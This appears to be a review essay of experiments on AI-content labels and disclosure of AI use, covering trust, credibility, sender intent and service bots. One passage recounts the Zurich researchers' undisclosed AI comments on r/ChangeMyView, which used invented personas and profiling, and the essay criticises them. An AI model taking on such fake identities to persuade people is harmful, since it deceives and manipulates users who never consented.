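Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the effect of labels on 1,354 people, using true and false claims paired with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels lowered belief in false claims with AI images, as intended, but also in true ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same drawback from two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, who became less willing to believe and share political news posts with labelled images even when the claims were true.

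*It Works When It Works* contradicts this. In its experiments on political images, the labels changed whether people thought a human had made an image, but not whether they thought it was truthful or how willing they were to engage with it. This shows that readers can keep the origin of a picture separate from the truth of its message, though in most of the experiments covered here they did not.

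The best evidence that AI labels make the general public see content as less accurate comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). The study used a British panel built from randomly drawn addresses, so its results apply to the whole population more reliably than those of most label studies, which recruit volunteers from commercial panels. In mid-2024, 3,861 people read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a page of BBC News. For half of them, it ended with "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

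The statement lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a 4-point scale. It changed neither support for the policy nor general worry about misinformation. The result for support matches the experiments on policy arguments.

Half of the participants read a short introduction to generative AI before the article. This reduced the label's accuracy penalty by 0.16 points, from roughly 0.24 to 0.08, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to increase the penalty. They suggest that the introduction made AI seem more normal. These participants also read that news media had begun using AI "to help produce" reports, so they may have pictured an AI that assists journalists instead of one that replaces them. This wording resembles the weaker definitions in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment.

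### A label that helped false posts

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that labelling posts as AI-generated lowered belief in correct science posts and raised belief in false ones. In spring 2024, 433 people in China each read eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all eight, basing four on articles that debunked health rumours and four on the rumours themselves. Each post appeared either without a label or below a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

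Participants rated the credibility of each post from 1 to 5. These are the differences from the rating of a correct post with a label, calculated from Lin and Zhang's model:

| | With AI label | Without label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct post | 0 | +0.21 |
| False post | +0.09 | −0.63 |

Without labels, people rated correct posts 0.84 points higher than false ones, so they could tell them apart reasonably well. With labels, the difference disappeared, because ratings of correct posts fell by 0.21 points and ratings of false posts rose by 0.71.

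Lin and Zhang explain this with the machine heuristic. They suggest that people see AI as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold and lacking in expertise, which hurts a careful explanation. They did not measure whether participants held either belief about the posts. The explanation also works only if both stereotypes apply selectively, because correct posts sound factual too and should have gained from the AI's apparent objectivity. Belief in the false food posts did rise less among people with more negative attitudes to AI, which fits the idea that a good opinion of AI caused the increase.

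Alternatively, the word "detected" may have made participants think that the platform had inspected the post and found nothing worse than AI. That would explain the gain for false posts but not the loss for correct ones. The experiment used only two correct and two false posts on each topic, and 85% of participants had a university degree, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies in which labels lowered belief in false claims. But if the result is right, an AI label could protect someone who spreads a false health claim, because readers would take the claim for the neutral output of a machine.

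### What labels do to posts without one

Labelling some posts may also change how people read unlabelled ones. If a platform marks AI pictures, users may assume that an unmarked picture is a photograph. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. Psychologists had found a similar effect earlier with fact-checks, where labelling some false headlines made other false headlines more believable.

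Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for this effect in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In two of the three groups, three of the AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each post had really happened.

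The two labels lowered belief in the pictures that carried them by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. These similar effects don't show that people ignore the difference between a process label and a harm label, because the harm label also stated, below the word "Misleading", that the post contained AI-generated media. The experiment therefore compared an AI notice with an AI notice plus a warning, and the warning made no measurable difference. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, adding a warning to the AI statement had lowered belief by roughly a further 0.11 standard deviations.

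Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations (interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect. That would be harmless, or even useful, if it applied only to real photographs. The increase was significant for real photographs. It was smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI pictures, but the study was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

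How much this matters depends on how many fakes a platform labels. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in a fake by about 0.09 and raised belief in an unlabelled picture by about 0.02. Assuming every unlabelled fake gains the full 0.02, however rare labels become, labelling would increase total belief in fakes only if it covered fewer than about one in six. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) that experts had identified. At that rate, labels would reduce belief in fakes overall.

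Other studies disagree about whether labelling some content makes the rest seem more authentic. It did in the experiments with 11,044 respondents. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, but their second experiment could not rule out an effect as large as the penalty on labelled ones. *It Works When It Works* offers a reason for the mixed results. Seeing labelled AI images made people more inclined to accept later unlabelled images as human-made, but also more sceptical of images in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

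A more serious side effect is that AI labels can help people who deceive without AI. A real photograph of a flooded street can carry a caption that gives the wrong city or year, and a process label will never appear on it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw AI labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. They attribute this to overreliance, meaning that participants used the label as a test of truth.

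### Suspecting a mistake or suspecting a person

Most of this evidence suggests that readers who see "AI-generated" doubt the reliability of the content, and little of it shows that they suspect the deployer of deception. The doubt about headlines disappears when readers learn that a journalist was involved, and it is much smaller than the doubt that a "False" label causes. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain AI label on a picture left people about as willing to share it, which would be odd if they thought somebody had made it to fool them. Willingness to share did fall, however, in the experiments with 11,044 respondents.

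Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether people suspect the sender's motives. Half of their participants read a one-sided article titled "UBI: A Brighter Future for All in the UK", and the other half read an article with arguments on both sides. If the label makes people suspect hidden persuasion, it should harm the one-sided article more, but the accuracy penalty was practically the same for both (interaction 0.023, p = .739). Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty comes from people's beliefs about authorship and production rather than from cues about what the communicator wants.

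That conclusion goes a little too far. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.07, so the experiment could have missed a 0.1-point difference in the penalty between the articles, which is more than half the average penalty. Participants also did not read that a campaign group had generated the article. A one-sided article is a weak cue to motive, particularly on a page that looks like BBC News, which many British readers would not suspect of campaigning for a basic income.

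Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, measured credibility and manipulation separately. They showed 207 Dutch participants a news item about either a donation to a museum or rising immigration, attributed to a human journalist or to AI. The AI label lowered the credibility of the source (p = .01) but did not significantly change how manipulative people found it (p = .38). We would expect this pattern if readers think AI gets things wrong but don't think anyone is using it against them.

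The questionnaire weakens this evidence, however, because it measured the source's perceived ability to mislead and not its perceived intention. Participants rated statements such as "I believe the source of the news article is able to mislead me". A person can agree with this about an AI and still think that nobody wants it to mislead them, or that a human journalist is just as able to. The sample was also too small to detect modest differences reliably, and about 40% of participants did not know afterwards whether a human had written the item.

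People care about the deployer's reasons when they learn them. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which news organisations explained why they had used generated images. People responded better when the reason was to protect somebody's privacy than when it was to save money. They also responded better to the privacy explanation than to a plain disclaimer, which suggests that readers who get no reason don't assume a good one. Generated images still reduced trust in the organisation compared with photographs, so explaining the motive did not remove the whole AI penalty.

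Researchers could separate the two suspicions by asking participants how likely the post is to contain an accidental error, how likely the sender is to want to mislead them, and what the sender would gain. The questions should name the person or organisation that published the post, because participants could take "the source" of an AI-labelled headline to mean the software. Half of the participants should answer these questions before rating accuracy and half afterwards, in case the order matters.

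Asking readers to estimate the facts behind a headline would reveal more than asking them to rate its accuracy. Suppose a labelled headline claims that a new flu vaccine prevents 60% of infections, and participants estimate the true figure. Readers who expect careless mistakes should guess both above and below 60, because an error could go either way, while readers who suspect a manufacturer of exaggerating should mostly guess below 60. Both groups might still give the headline the same low accuracy rating.

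Another test would be how readers rate an unlabelled, human-written headline that the same sender publishes later. Readers who think the sender is dishonest would have reason to rate it lower, but readers who only distrust the software would not. Participants in most of these experiments could not have linked a post to its sender, because the posts had no source or the researchers had removed or blurred the names.

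An experiment could also add one of two sentences to the label, chosen at random: "An editor checked the figures" or "The vaccine's manufacturer had no part in this post". The sentence about the editor should restore more belief if people mainly doubt the software, and the sentence about the manufacturer should restore more if they mainly suspect a seller. Mentioning an editor might also reassure people about the publisher's honesty, so participants would still need to answer the separate questions about error and intent.

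## Personal and workplace messages written with AI

A thank-you note contains few facts that AI could get wrong, so people who think less of one because AI wrote it must be worried about something other than errors. The deployer here is the sender, often somebody the reader knows, and the message is partly evidence about that person. Readers want to know whether the friend is really grateful, or whether the job applicant sent the same letter to fifty companies. Care and honesty are therefore the two of the four parts of a deployer's intent that matter most in these messages.

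### What a sender loses by using AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, start from signalling theory, which holds that a signal is more believable when it takes more effort to send. A handwritten apology takes time, so someone who isn't sorry is less likely to write one. With generative AI, a long, thoughtful message takes almost no effort, so it should be weaker evidence of what the sender feels.

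In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex, which was a friend's thank-you, a nanny's application, a cover letter for a data analyst's job or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, and each text stayed the same whatever participants learned about its origin. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence, and Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a single score with an average of 0.

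| What participants learned about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be Alex's or an AI's | 0.13 |
| AI generated all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Knowing that AI wrote the email lowered ratings of Alex by 1.33 points, or roughly 1.33 standard deviations. That is almost ten times as much as the plain AI label reduced belief in pictures in the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, although ratings of a friend and of a news claim are hard to compare. One participant wrote that Alex seemed "lazy and insincere".

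Some of this loss may have little to do with AI as such. Participants learned that Alex had not changed a word of the output, so they may have been judging Alex's lack of care as well as the use of AI. A friend who copied a thank-you note from a website without changing it might look nearly as bad. Zhu and Molnar describe an earlier experiment by Glikson and Asscher, in which readers found an apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive when the sender had used AI, but reacted more mildly if the AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar. However, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an AI penalty both for messages that AI wrote entirely and for messages that it only helped to write. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), which tested several levels of AI use on 261 readers, opinions of the author fell most for social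 and interpersonal writing.

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment with 654 new participants and more casual messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had spent, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. All three estimates were lower when participants knew AI had written the message. The lower estimates of mental effort and accuracy together accounted for the whole AI penalty.

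This result fits the pathway claim well, since effort and sincerity are close to care and honesty. But it has the weakness of all mediation analyses in which participants rate the mediators. The measures also overlap, because the impression of Alex in the first experiment included the traits "diligent" and "sincere". Perceived effort can therefore explain the whole penalty partly because it measures the same thing. Researchers could run a stronger test by telling some readers that the sender spent an hour rewriting the AI's draft and others that the sender pressed a button, then measuring how much of the penalty remained.

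### Readers who assume a human wrote the message

In both experiments, participants who were not told who wrote the email liked Alex as much as those who knew Alex had written it. In the second, the uninformed participants also assumed as much mental effort had gone into the email as did those who knew a human had written it.

Zhu and Molnar estimated how strongly people suspected AI when they knew it was a possibility. If an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions of the two groups that were certain of the source, the weight on AI is the reader's estimate of its probability. That weight is (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 19%. They consider these readers too trusting, because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

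That comparison is unfair to the readers. On average, participants had used AI for messages on only 2.25 of the 14 days, and presumably wrote some messages without it even on those days. For an ordinary message, 19% is therefore a reasonable guess, or even a high one. The 14% estimate for the cover letter is probably too low. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may also know that AI use is likely but prefer not to act on it, because wrongly accusing a friend of sending an AI-written thank-you message is worse than being fooled.

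The uninformed group is better evidence of naivety, because the same calculation puts their suspicion at roughly zero. Molnar writes in The Conversation, a site where academics describe their research for the public, that frequent users of AI penalised known AI use slightly less than others did but were no more likely to suspect it. An AI label can therefore matter more on a personal email than on a chatbot, where nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Zhu and Molnar collected their data in 2024 and 2025, though, and people may have become more suspicious since.

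### How much a message reveals

Readers might penalize a thank-you note written with AI because they see AI use as evidence that the sender is cold, or only because the note no longer gives them evidence that the sender is warm. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* separates these explanations using diagnosticity, which is how much a message reveals about its sender's character. An apology is diagnostic of warmth if warm people are much more likely than cold people to write it.

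In the first of two experiments, 119 people imagined receiving a text message from their friend John after a neighbourhood event had gone badly. John either apologised or blamed the participant. For half of them, the message ended with a note that John had written parts of it with the help of AI. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person was to write like this, and how likely a cold person was. The score is the first rating divided by the sum of the two. If somebody answers 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that the participant thought a warm person and a cold person were equally likely to write the message.

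With the AI label, the apology's score fell from 0.75 to 0.50 and the accusation's rose from 0.39 to 0.50. On average, both labelled messages had become uninformative.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a new colleague is warm, and treats the scores as relative probabilities. An unlabelled apology raises that estimate to (0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), or 82%.

| Message from the colleague | Score | Chance that the colleague is warm |
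|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 60% |
| Apology | 0.75 | 82% |
| Apology with AI label | 0.50 | 60% |
| Accusation | 0.39 | 49% |
| Accusation with AI label | 0.50 | 60% |

Compared with an unlabelled message, an AI label lowers the apologetic colleague's rating by 22 percentage points, but not below the 60% it was before the message. The label raises the accusing colleague's rating by 11 points. If AI use were itself a bad sign, the labelled apology would leave the colleague below 60%, and the labelled accusation would leave them lower than the unlabelled one.

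The second experiment measured warmth directly, with 280 people and a 7-point scale. With the AI label, John's warmth fell from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked the participant and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised. It rose slightly when he boasted (4.08 to 4.31) or accused (4.08 to 4.22), but neither rise was significant. The label didn't make the sender of an unpleasant message seem less warm, which suggests that a general dislike of AI isn't the whole explanation. The evidence that the label helps such a sender is weak, and with about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a rise of half a point. The score for accusations didn't rise significantly in the first experiment either.

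Participants who saw the label also explained why they thought John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons they gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the right words, 30 that the topic was sensitive and 22 that he was short of time. Only 11 mentioned laziness, and 9 suggested that he didn't care about the participant. Few people inferred a bad motive, but the label still lowered John's warmth rating by about a point for the apology, and his competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09 across all four kinds of message.

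These reasons are much kinder than the remarks about Alex, probably because John had help with only parts of his message, while Alex sent an AI's text unchanged. Readers seem to take partial help as a sign that someone struggled with the words, and complete delegation as a sign that they didn't try.

### Advice from a colleague

In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested how people respond to workplace advice when the sender admits to using AI. They analysed answers from 232 full-time employees in Britain, the US and Canada. Each read four email exchanges in which one employee of an invented London marketing agency asked another for advice. The adviser was either reliable (helpful and knowledgeable) or not, and gave either a strong argument with data or a weak one based on opinion. Half of the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the adviser's sign-off,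 though humans had written all the emails.

Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the first employee was to follow the advice, before and after reading the exchange. Karabelnicoff and Madsen compared their answers with a Bayesian model, which calculates how far a rational person should change a belief. In the model, an email should change someone's mind more if they are much more likely to receive it when its conclusion is true than when it is false. This is the case for a strong argument from a reliable colleague, whereas people receive weak arguments and hear from unreliable colleagues whether the conclusion is true or not.

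The note about ChatGPT lowered the change in belief by 7.15 points. A reliable adviser raised it by 20.92 points compared with an unreliable one, and a strong argument raised it by 18.70 points compared with a weak one. These two effects were about the same size with and without the note, and the model explained 86.5% of the variation without the note and 85.6% with it. Participants therefore discounted an AI-edited email by a fixed amount but otherwise weighed the adviser and the argument in the same way.

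Although the effect of reliability was about the same size, it may have weakened modestly. The published statistics imply that the experiment could have missed a change of roughly 5 points, about a quarter of the effect.

This only appears to conflict with diagnosticity, which predicts that an AI label should blur the difference between good and bad senders. The label on John's apology weakened what readers could infer about him from his message. The agency scenarios set the adviser's helpfulness and knowledge independently of the AI note, so readers did not have to infer them from the email's style. An AI label probably matters less to someone who has worked with the sender for years than to someone reading a stranger's cover letter.

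The experiment also bears on the pathway claim. Helpfulness is part of the adviser's good faith, and holding it constant did not remove the AI penalty. The penalty also did not vary with reliability. On the size claim, reliability had almost three times the effect of the label, but it combined good faith with expertise, so its 20.92-point effect can't all be attributed to intent.

A loss of 7 points is much larger than the 1 point that Gallegos and colleagues found when they labelled policy arguments. Some of the difference may arise because participants predicted whether the advice would convince somebody else, rather than saying whether it convinced them. They may have expected that person to mind ChatGPT more than they themselves did.

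### Admitting, hiding and being found out

The researchers revealed that Alex, John and the adviser had used AI. Real senders decide whether to admit it, and that decision gives recipients further evidence about them.

*The transparency dilemma: how AI disclosure erodes trust* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people trusted a person or company less after learning that they had disclosed using AI. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when firms disclosed AI use in their advertisements, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology.

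Trust fell even when senders said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked its output. By contrast, Altay and Gilardi found no significant loss for headlines when they defined the label to mean that AI had only polished the text. Who gives the explanation may matter, because the definition came from the researchers, whereas a sender who says "I only used it for proofreading" has a reason to play down AI's role.

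People lost more trust when somebody else exposed their AI use than when they admitted it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) conclude in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* that it may be better to admit AI use from the start. That advice depends on the risk of exposure. If, for example, admission lowers trust in a sender by 0.4 points and exposure lowers it by 1.0, a sender who cares only about reputation does better on average by hiding AI use as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. Many senders can reasonably estimate a lower chance than that, since uninformed readers hardly suspect AI use.

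In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested how people respond when an institution they depend on for health advice admits using AI or is exposed for it. In December 2024, 1,500 Americans saw four real posts, presumably made by humans, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts were about antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss. Some participants saw a notice that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a notice that no AI was involved, and some saw nothing about AI. The rest also saw no notice, but after the last post they read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been making such posts with AI and had decided not to disclose it.

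An early notice that AI was used lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a 7-point scale, and a notice saying "edited" did no better than one saying "generated". When the AI use was exposed later, trust in the CDC itself was 0.50 points lower than with an early notice. People rated the agency as no more transparent with an early notice than without one.

Long and colleagues report in their results that disclosing AI use lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18 points, but their discussion says early disclosure had no effect on trust in the agency. Both statements can be true if the 0.18 is an average over everyone who learned of the AI use, early or late. With three groups of similar size, a loss of 0.50 in the exposed group alone would produce an average loss of 0.17. On this reading, people think less of a message when the sender admits using AI, but they lose trust in the sender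 when the AI use is hidden and then exposed.

Long and colleagues also report that people who saw an early notice learned 17% less from the posts, which overstates the effect. The 17% appears to be the fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got 79% of the answers right on average, so a 17% fall in the odds lowers the share of correct answers by only about 3 percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight.

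Participants who got early notice and those who learned through late exposure both believed that AI had made the posts. The groups differed in what the CDC had done, so distrust of machines can't easily explain the additional loss after late exposure. But the late message described a general practice at the agency, while the early notices covered only the four posts, so exposed participants may have imagined more AI use. They also read that the CDC had deliberately decided to hide its AI use. No group learned that the CDC had hidden something other than AI, such as an advertising firm that wrote its posts, so the experiment can't show whether hidden AI use is worse than other secrets.

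Older research suggests that much of this effect has nothing to do with AI. In three experiments on companies, bad news did less damage when the company revealed it than when somebody else did (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013, *Softening the Blow*). Setionago (2026) similarly reports in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that people viewed open AI use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. Recipients of real messages can rarely make that comparison, because they don't know about the secret use.

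### What hiding AI use reveals about a sender

People who hide their AI use often don't mean to deceive anyone, but those who find out tend to conclude that they did. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), people gave other reasons for keeping quiet. One said "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and another was proud of work done with AI but wary of the stigma. Some would tell colleagues but not clients. Those most willing to disclose their AI use wanted to avoid taking credit they hadn't earned.

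The diagnosticity score applies to hiding AI use as well as to apologies. Suppose that 90% of senders who want to mislead hide their AI use, and 75% of senders who are only embarrassed hide it too. The score is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75) = 0.55, barely above 0.5, which would mean that hiding is no evidence of intent. As penalties for using AI lead more people to hide it, hiding becomes weaker evidence of dishonesty. It is stronger evidence of bad intent when the sender had a clear duty to be open or lied when asked, or when a company replaced its staff with AI to save money and pretended otherwise.

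The best-known case of hidden AI messages involved several kinds of misconduct. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months. The researchers posted more than a thousand comments from accounts that looked like ordinary users. They gave some accounts invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. They also used AI to guess people's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts and tailor the arguments to them. The forum's rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments, and its users had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

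Many users were furious, and the moderators complained to the university. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. They had defended the study by arguing that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be.

While the experiment was running, the AI comments won deltas several times as often as human comments, according to the researchers' draft. Users who changed their minds evidently didn't object to the text itself, which is consistent with Zhu and Molnar's finding that people assume a human author. The reaction afterwards also shows that people can be angry at a deployer's methods even when its aim is worthy.

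We can't tell from the reaction how much of the anger was about AI. Every user who learned that AI had written the comments also learned about the false identities, the profiling, the broken rules and the lack of consent. A human research assistant who pretended to be a rape victim to win arguments would surely have caused outrage too. The people who protested were also not a random sample of the people who read the comments. To separate the causes, researchers could describe the study to a new sample in different versions, varying whether the comments were written by humans or AI, whether the identities were real, and whether participants had consented. If the versions with human authors and invented identities caused nearly as much anger as the real study, the AI would have been a minor part of the offence.

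### A broken norm or a bad motive

Schilke and Reimann argue that people who admit using AI lose trust because they seem less legitimate, meaning that their conduct seems less proper and normal for the setting. On this account, people expect others to do their own writing and thinking, and AI use breaks that norm. Trust could then fall even if nobody suspects the sender of laziness or deceit. The rival explanation is that readers infer bad motives, for example that the sender couldn't be bothered or is faking a feeling.

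Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divide legitimacy into three perceptions: whether people usually work this way (typicality), how dedicated the person is to the job (commitment), and whether the work is sincere and their own (authenticity). They expected that when a sender admitted using AI, people would see this as untypical and therefore doubt the sender's commitment and authenticity.

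In the first study, 130 Americans imagined an acquaintance in human resources using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who found something inappropriate about this then explained how it might violate three kinds of legitimacy, and ChatGPT scored their answers. Concerns about typicality, commitment and authenticity each dominated the answers to the matching question. This is weak support because the questions suggested the answers. For example, one question defined moral legitimacy as the extent to which actions are "the right things to do and sincere", and people answered it by writing about sincerity.

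The second study was an experiment in which 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 when participants learned that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and 2.81 when they learned nothing about AI (p = .03). The mediation analysis was consistent with the predicted order, although Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that the analysis can't establish that order.

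In an additional analysis that included all three perceptions together, only commitment and authenticity were still associated with trust. Typicality, the part of legitimacy that concerns only norms, had almost no association of its own (b = 0.02, p = .71). Commitment and authenticity are judgements about whether the director cares and is sincere, so they are hard to distinguish from judgements about motive. The data therefore fit the explanation based on motive at least as well as the one based on norms, although 94 people are too few to settle the question.

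Motive also explains better than legitimacy why people lose more trust in someone whose AI use is exposed than in someone who admits it. Hidden AI use is no less typical than admitted AI use, so the additional loss of trust must come from the hiding. Schilke and Reimann could answer that secrecy also breaks a norm, and legitimacy is broad enough to include that. But the norm of openness exists largely because secrecy gives others a reason to doubt one's honesty, so this answer still depends on motive.

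Neither explanation requires readers to think that the sender wishes them harm. People mostly gave kind reasons for John's use of AI, but they still saw him as less warm because his apology was no longer good evidence of remorse. When senders admit using AI, the loss of evidence that they care explains more of these results than suspicion of bad intent does. Suspicion of dishonesty becomes important when someone else reveals the AI use.

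The two explanations also lead to different predictions about whether the AI penalty will last. If it comes from AI being unusual, it should fade as people get used to AI, and people who use AI themselves should already penalise it very little. In the experiments by Zhu and Molnar, people who used AI at least every other day were only slightly more lenient. If the penalty exists because an AI message is weaker evidence of effort, familiarity won't remove it, because knowing how little work a generated thank-you note takes gives people no more reason to be touched by it.

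## Service bots, price offers and money games

When a hotel chatbot changes a booking correctly, guests have little reason to doubt its facts and don't expect it to feel anything, but they may still wonder who benefits from its use. Who benefits is the fourth part of a deployer's intent, and researchers can vary it more easily in shops and money games than in messages because they only have to change who gets the money.

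### Why customers rate a bot lower

Customers are less satisfied with a bot than with a human even when both give identical service. *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with real transactions, both in person and online. According to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers*, these involved coffee shops, hotel bookings and phone companies, and the researchers told some participants that their chatbot was a human. People who thought they were dealing with a bot gave lower ratings whether or not they were right, so the lower ratings came from that belief rather than from the quality of the service.

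The loss is moderate. Science Says' *How to get people to like your chatbot*, a newsletter summary of the experiments, reports a loss of 8.8% in a Dutch coffee shop where a humanoid robot called Pepper took orders, and 8.46% in an online experiment.

Castelo and colleagues explain the loss by what customers believe about the company. *Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, describes this as a belief that the company is cutting costs and maximising profit at the customer's expense. Nobody told the customers why the company used a bot, so they inferred this intent. Their belief is also about the deployer, whereas most of the doubts about labelled headlines seemed to concern the software.

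If customers rate a bot lower than a human because they think the company is keeping the savings, they should stop when the company shares those savings. Castelo and colleagues tested this by offering a price discount with the bot, and the gap in ratings disappeared. According to Science Says, the discount was 20%, and ratings of the discounted bot differed from ratings of a human by only 0.39%.

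This is some of the best support for the pathway claim, because the researchers changed who gained from the bot instead of only asking customers about the company's motives. When they did, the AI penalty went away.

The discount did two things at once, however. It gave customers a reason to think better of the company, and it gave them cheaper coffee. In the comparison that Science Says describes, the human charged full price, so at least two explanations fit the result. These invented ratings show why:

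| Explanation (satisfaction from 1 to 7) | Human, full price | Bot, full price | Bot, discount | Human, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The discount only removes the suspicion of greed | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The discount pleases everyone by the same amount | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The first three columns are the same in both rows. In the top row, the discount removes the AI penalty. In the bottom row, the penalty is half a point at either price, and the discount offsets it. Only a condition in which a human also offers the discount can distinguish the two. The top row is plausible if customers rate the service separately from the price, but people who have just saved a fifth of the bill often feel better about everything.

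Castelo and colleagues also reversed the gap by using a bot that was much faster than a human and answered every question just as well. Customers were up to 55% more satisfied with the bot, according to Science Says. The researchers saw this as another way for a company to show that automation benefits customers. But the bot and the human no longer gave the same service, and customers would presumably also have preferred a fast human to a slow one. The reversal shows that good service can outweigh the AI penalty, but it is weaker evidence about motive than the discount result.

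### Food and advertisements made with AI

Buyers also seem to suspect cost-cutting when a company uses AI where they can't see it. Ruan, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Cutting or Trust Building*, ran three experiments on white tea, wine and rice wine. In the first, 160 people in China saw a box of tea labelled either "Produced via AI-based Methods" or "Produced via Traditional Methods" and read a description of how the company made it. Across the experiments, people were less willing to buy the AI-made products.

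Ruan and colleagues explain this by proposing that buyers infer that the company uses AI to save money, and from that infer that it has an ulterior motive. The second inference doesn't follow from the first, since a company can save money openly and pass some of the savings on. Buyers seem to make it because they assume that the company saves money by lowering the quality of the product. The AI penalty was smaller for companies with a high reputation, which fits this explanation well, because people who already think well of a company have less reason to suspect that it uses AI out of greed.

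The experiments make such a penalty easier to find. Ruan and colleagues call their choice of products conservative because buyers strongly expect traditional methods for them. The opposite seems true, since people who want hand-picked tea are the most likely to object to a machine. A product such as frozen peas would have been a harder test. The description of the traditional tea also praised the workers' experience and craftsmanship, so participants may have been rewarding skill as much as punishing AI. The chain rests only on a mediation analysis.

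A company can tell people why it uses AI. Researchers at Hankyong National University in South Korea tested the effect of doing so in *The Impact of Generative AI Images on Consumer Attitudes in Advertising* (2025). In one experiment, 79 people who knew where an image came from liked a human-made one more than an AI-generated one, by about half a standard deviation. In a second experiment, with 209 people, the researchers gave a reason for using AI. When the reason was to protect privacy, people rated the AI image about as highly as a human-made one. When it was to save money, trust and intention to buy fell significantly, but preference for the advertisement did not.

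The reasons rank in the same order as in Li and Lu's experiment on news organisations, where the privacy reason did not remove the whole AI penalty. It may not have removed all of it here either. The experiment compared a human-made image and three different reasons (the third was visual appeal), so only about fifty people saw each version. With groups that small, a true loss of half a standard deviation would go undetected roughly one time in four, and a smaller loss would usually go undetected.

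The most useful comparison for the pathway claim would be with an AI image presented without a reason for using AI. If viewers assume by default that the advertiser is saving money, they should rate that image as low as the one with the cost explanation.

### Bad offers and good offers

Customers sometimes respond better to a bot than to a person. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, studied how customers react when an offer is better or worse than they expected. In one example, a passenger takes an Uber downtown and then finds that the fare home has tripled. Passengers who get that price from an AI are more likely to accept it, more satisfied and more inclined to use Uber again than passengers who get it from a human. If the return fare is unexpectedly low, passengers react better to the human.

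Garvey and colleagues explain both results by arguing that people see an AI as having weaker intentions than a human, so it seems neither selfish nor kind. A human who triples the fare looks greedy, and one who cuts it looks generous. When an AI does the same things, it seems to be just producing a number, so customers have nobody to resent or thank. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that people rated ChatGPT as less intent on persuading them.

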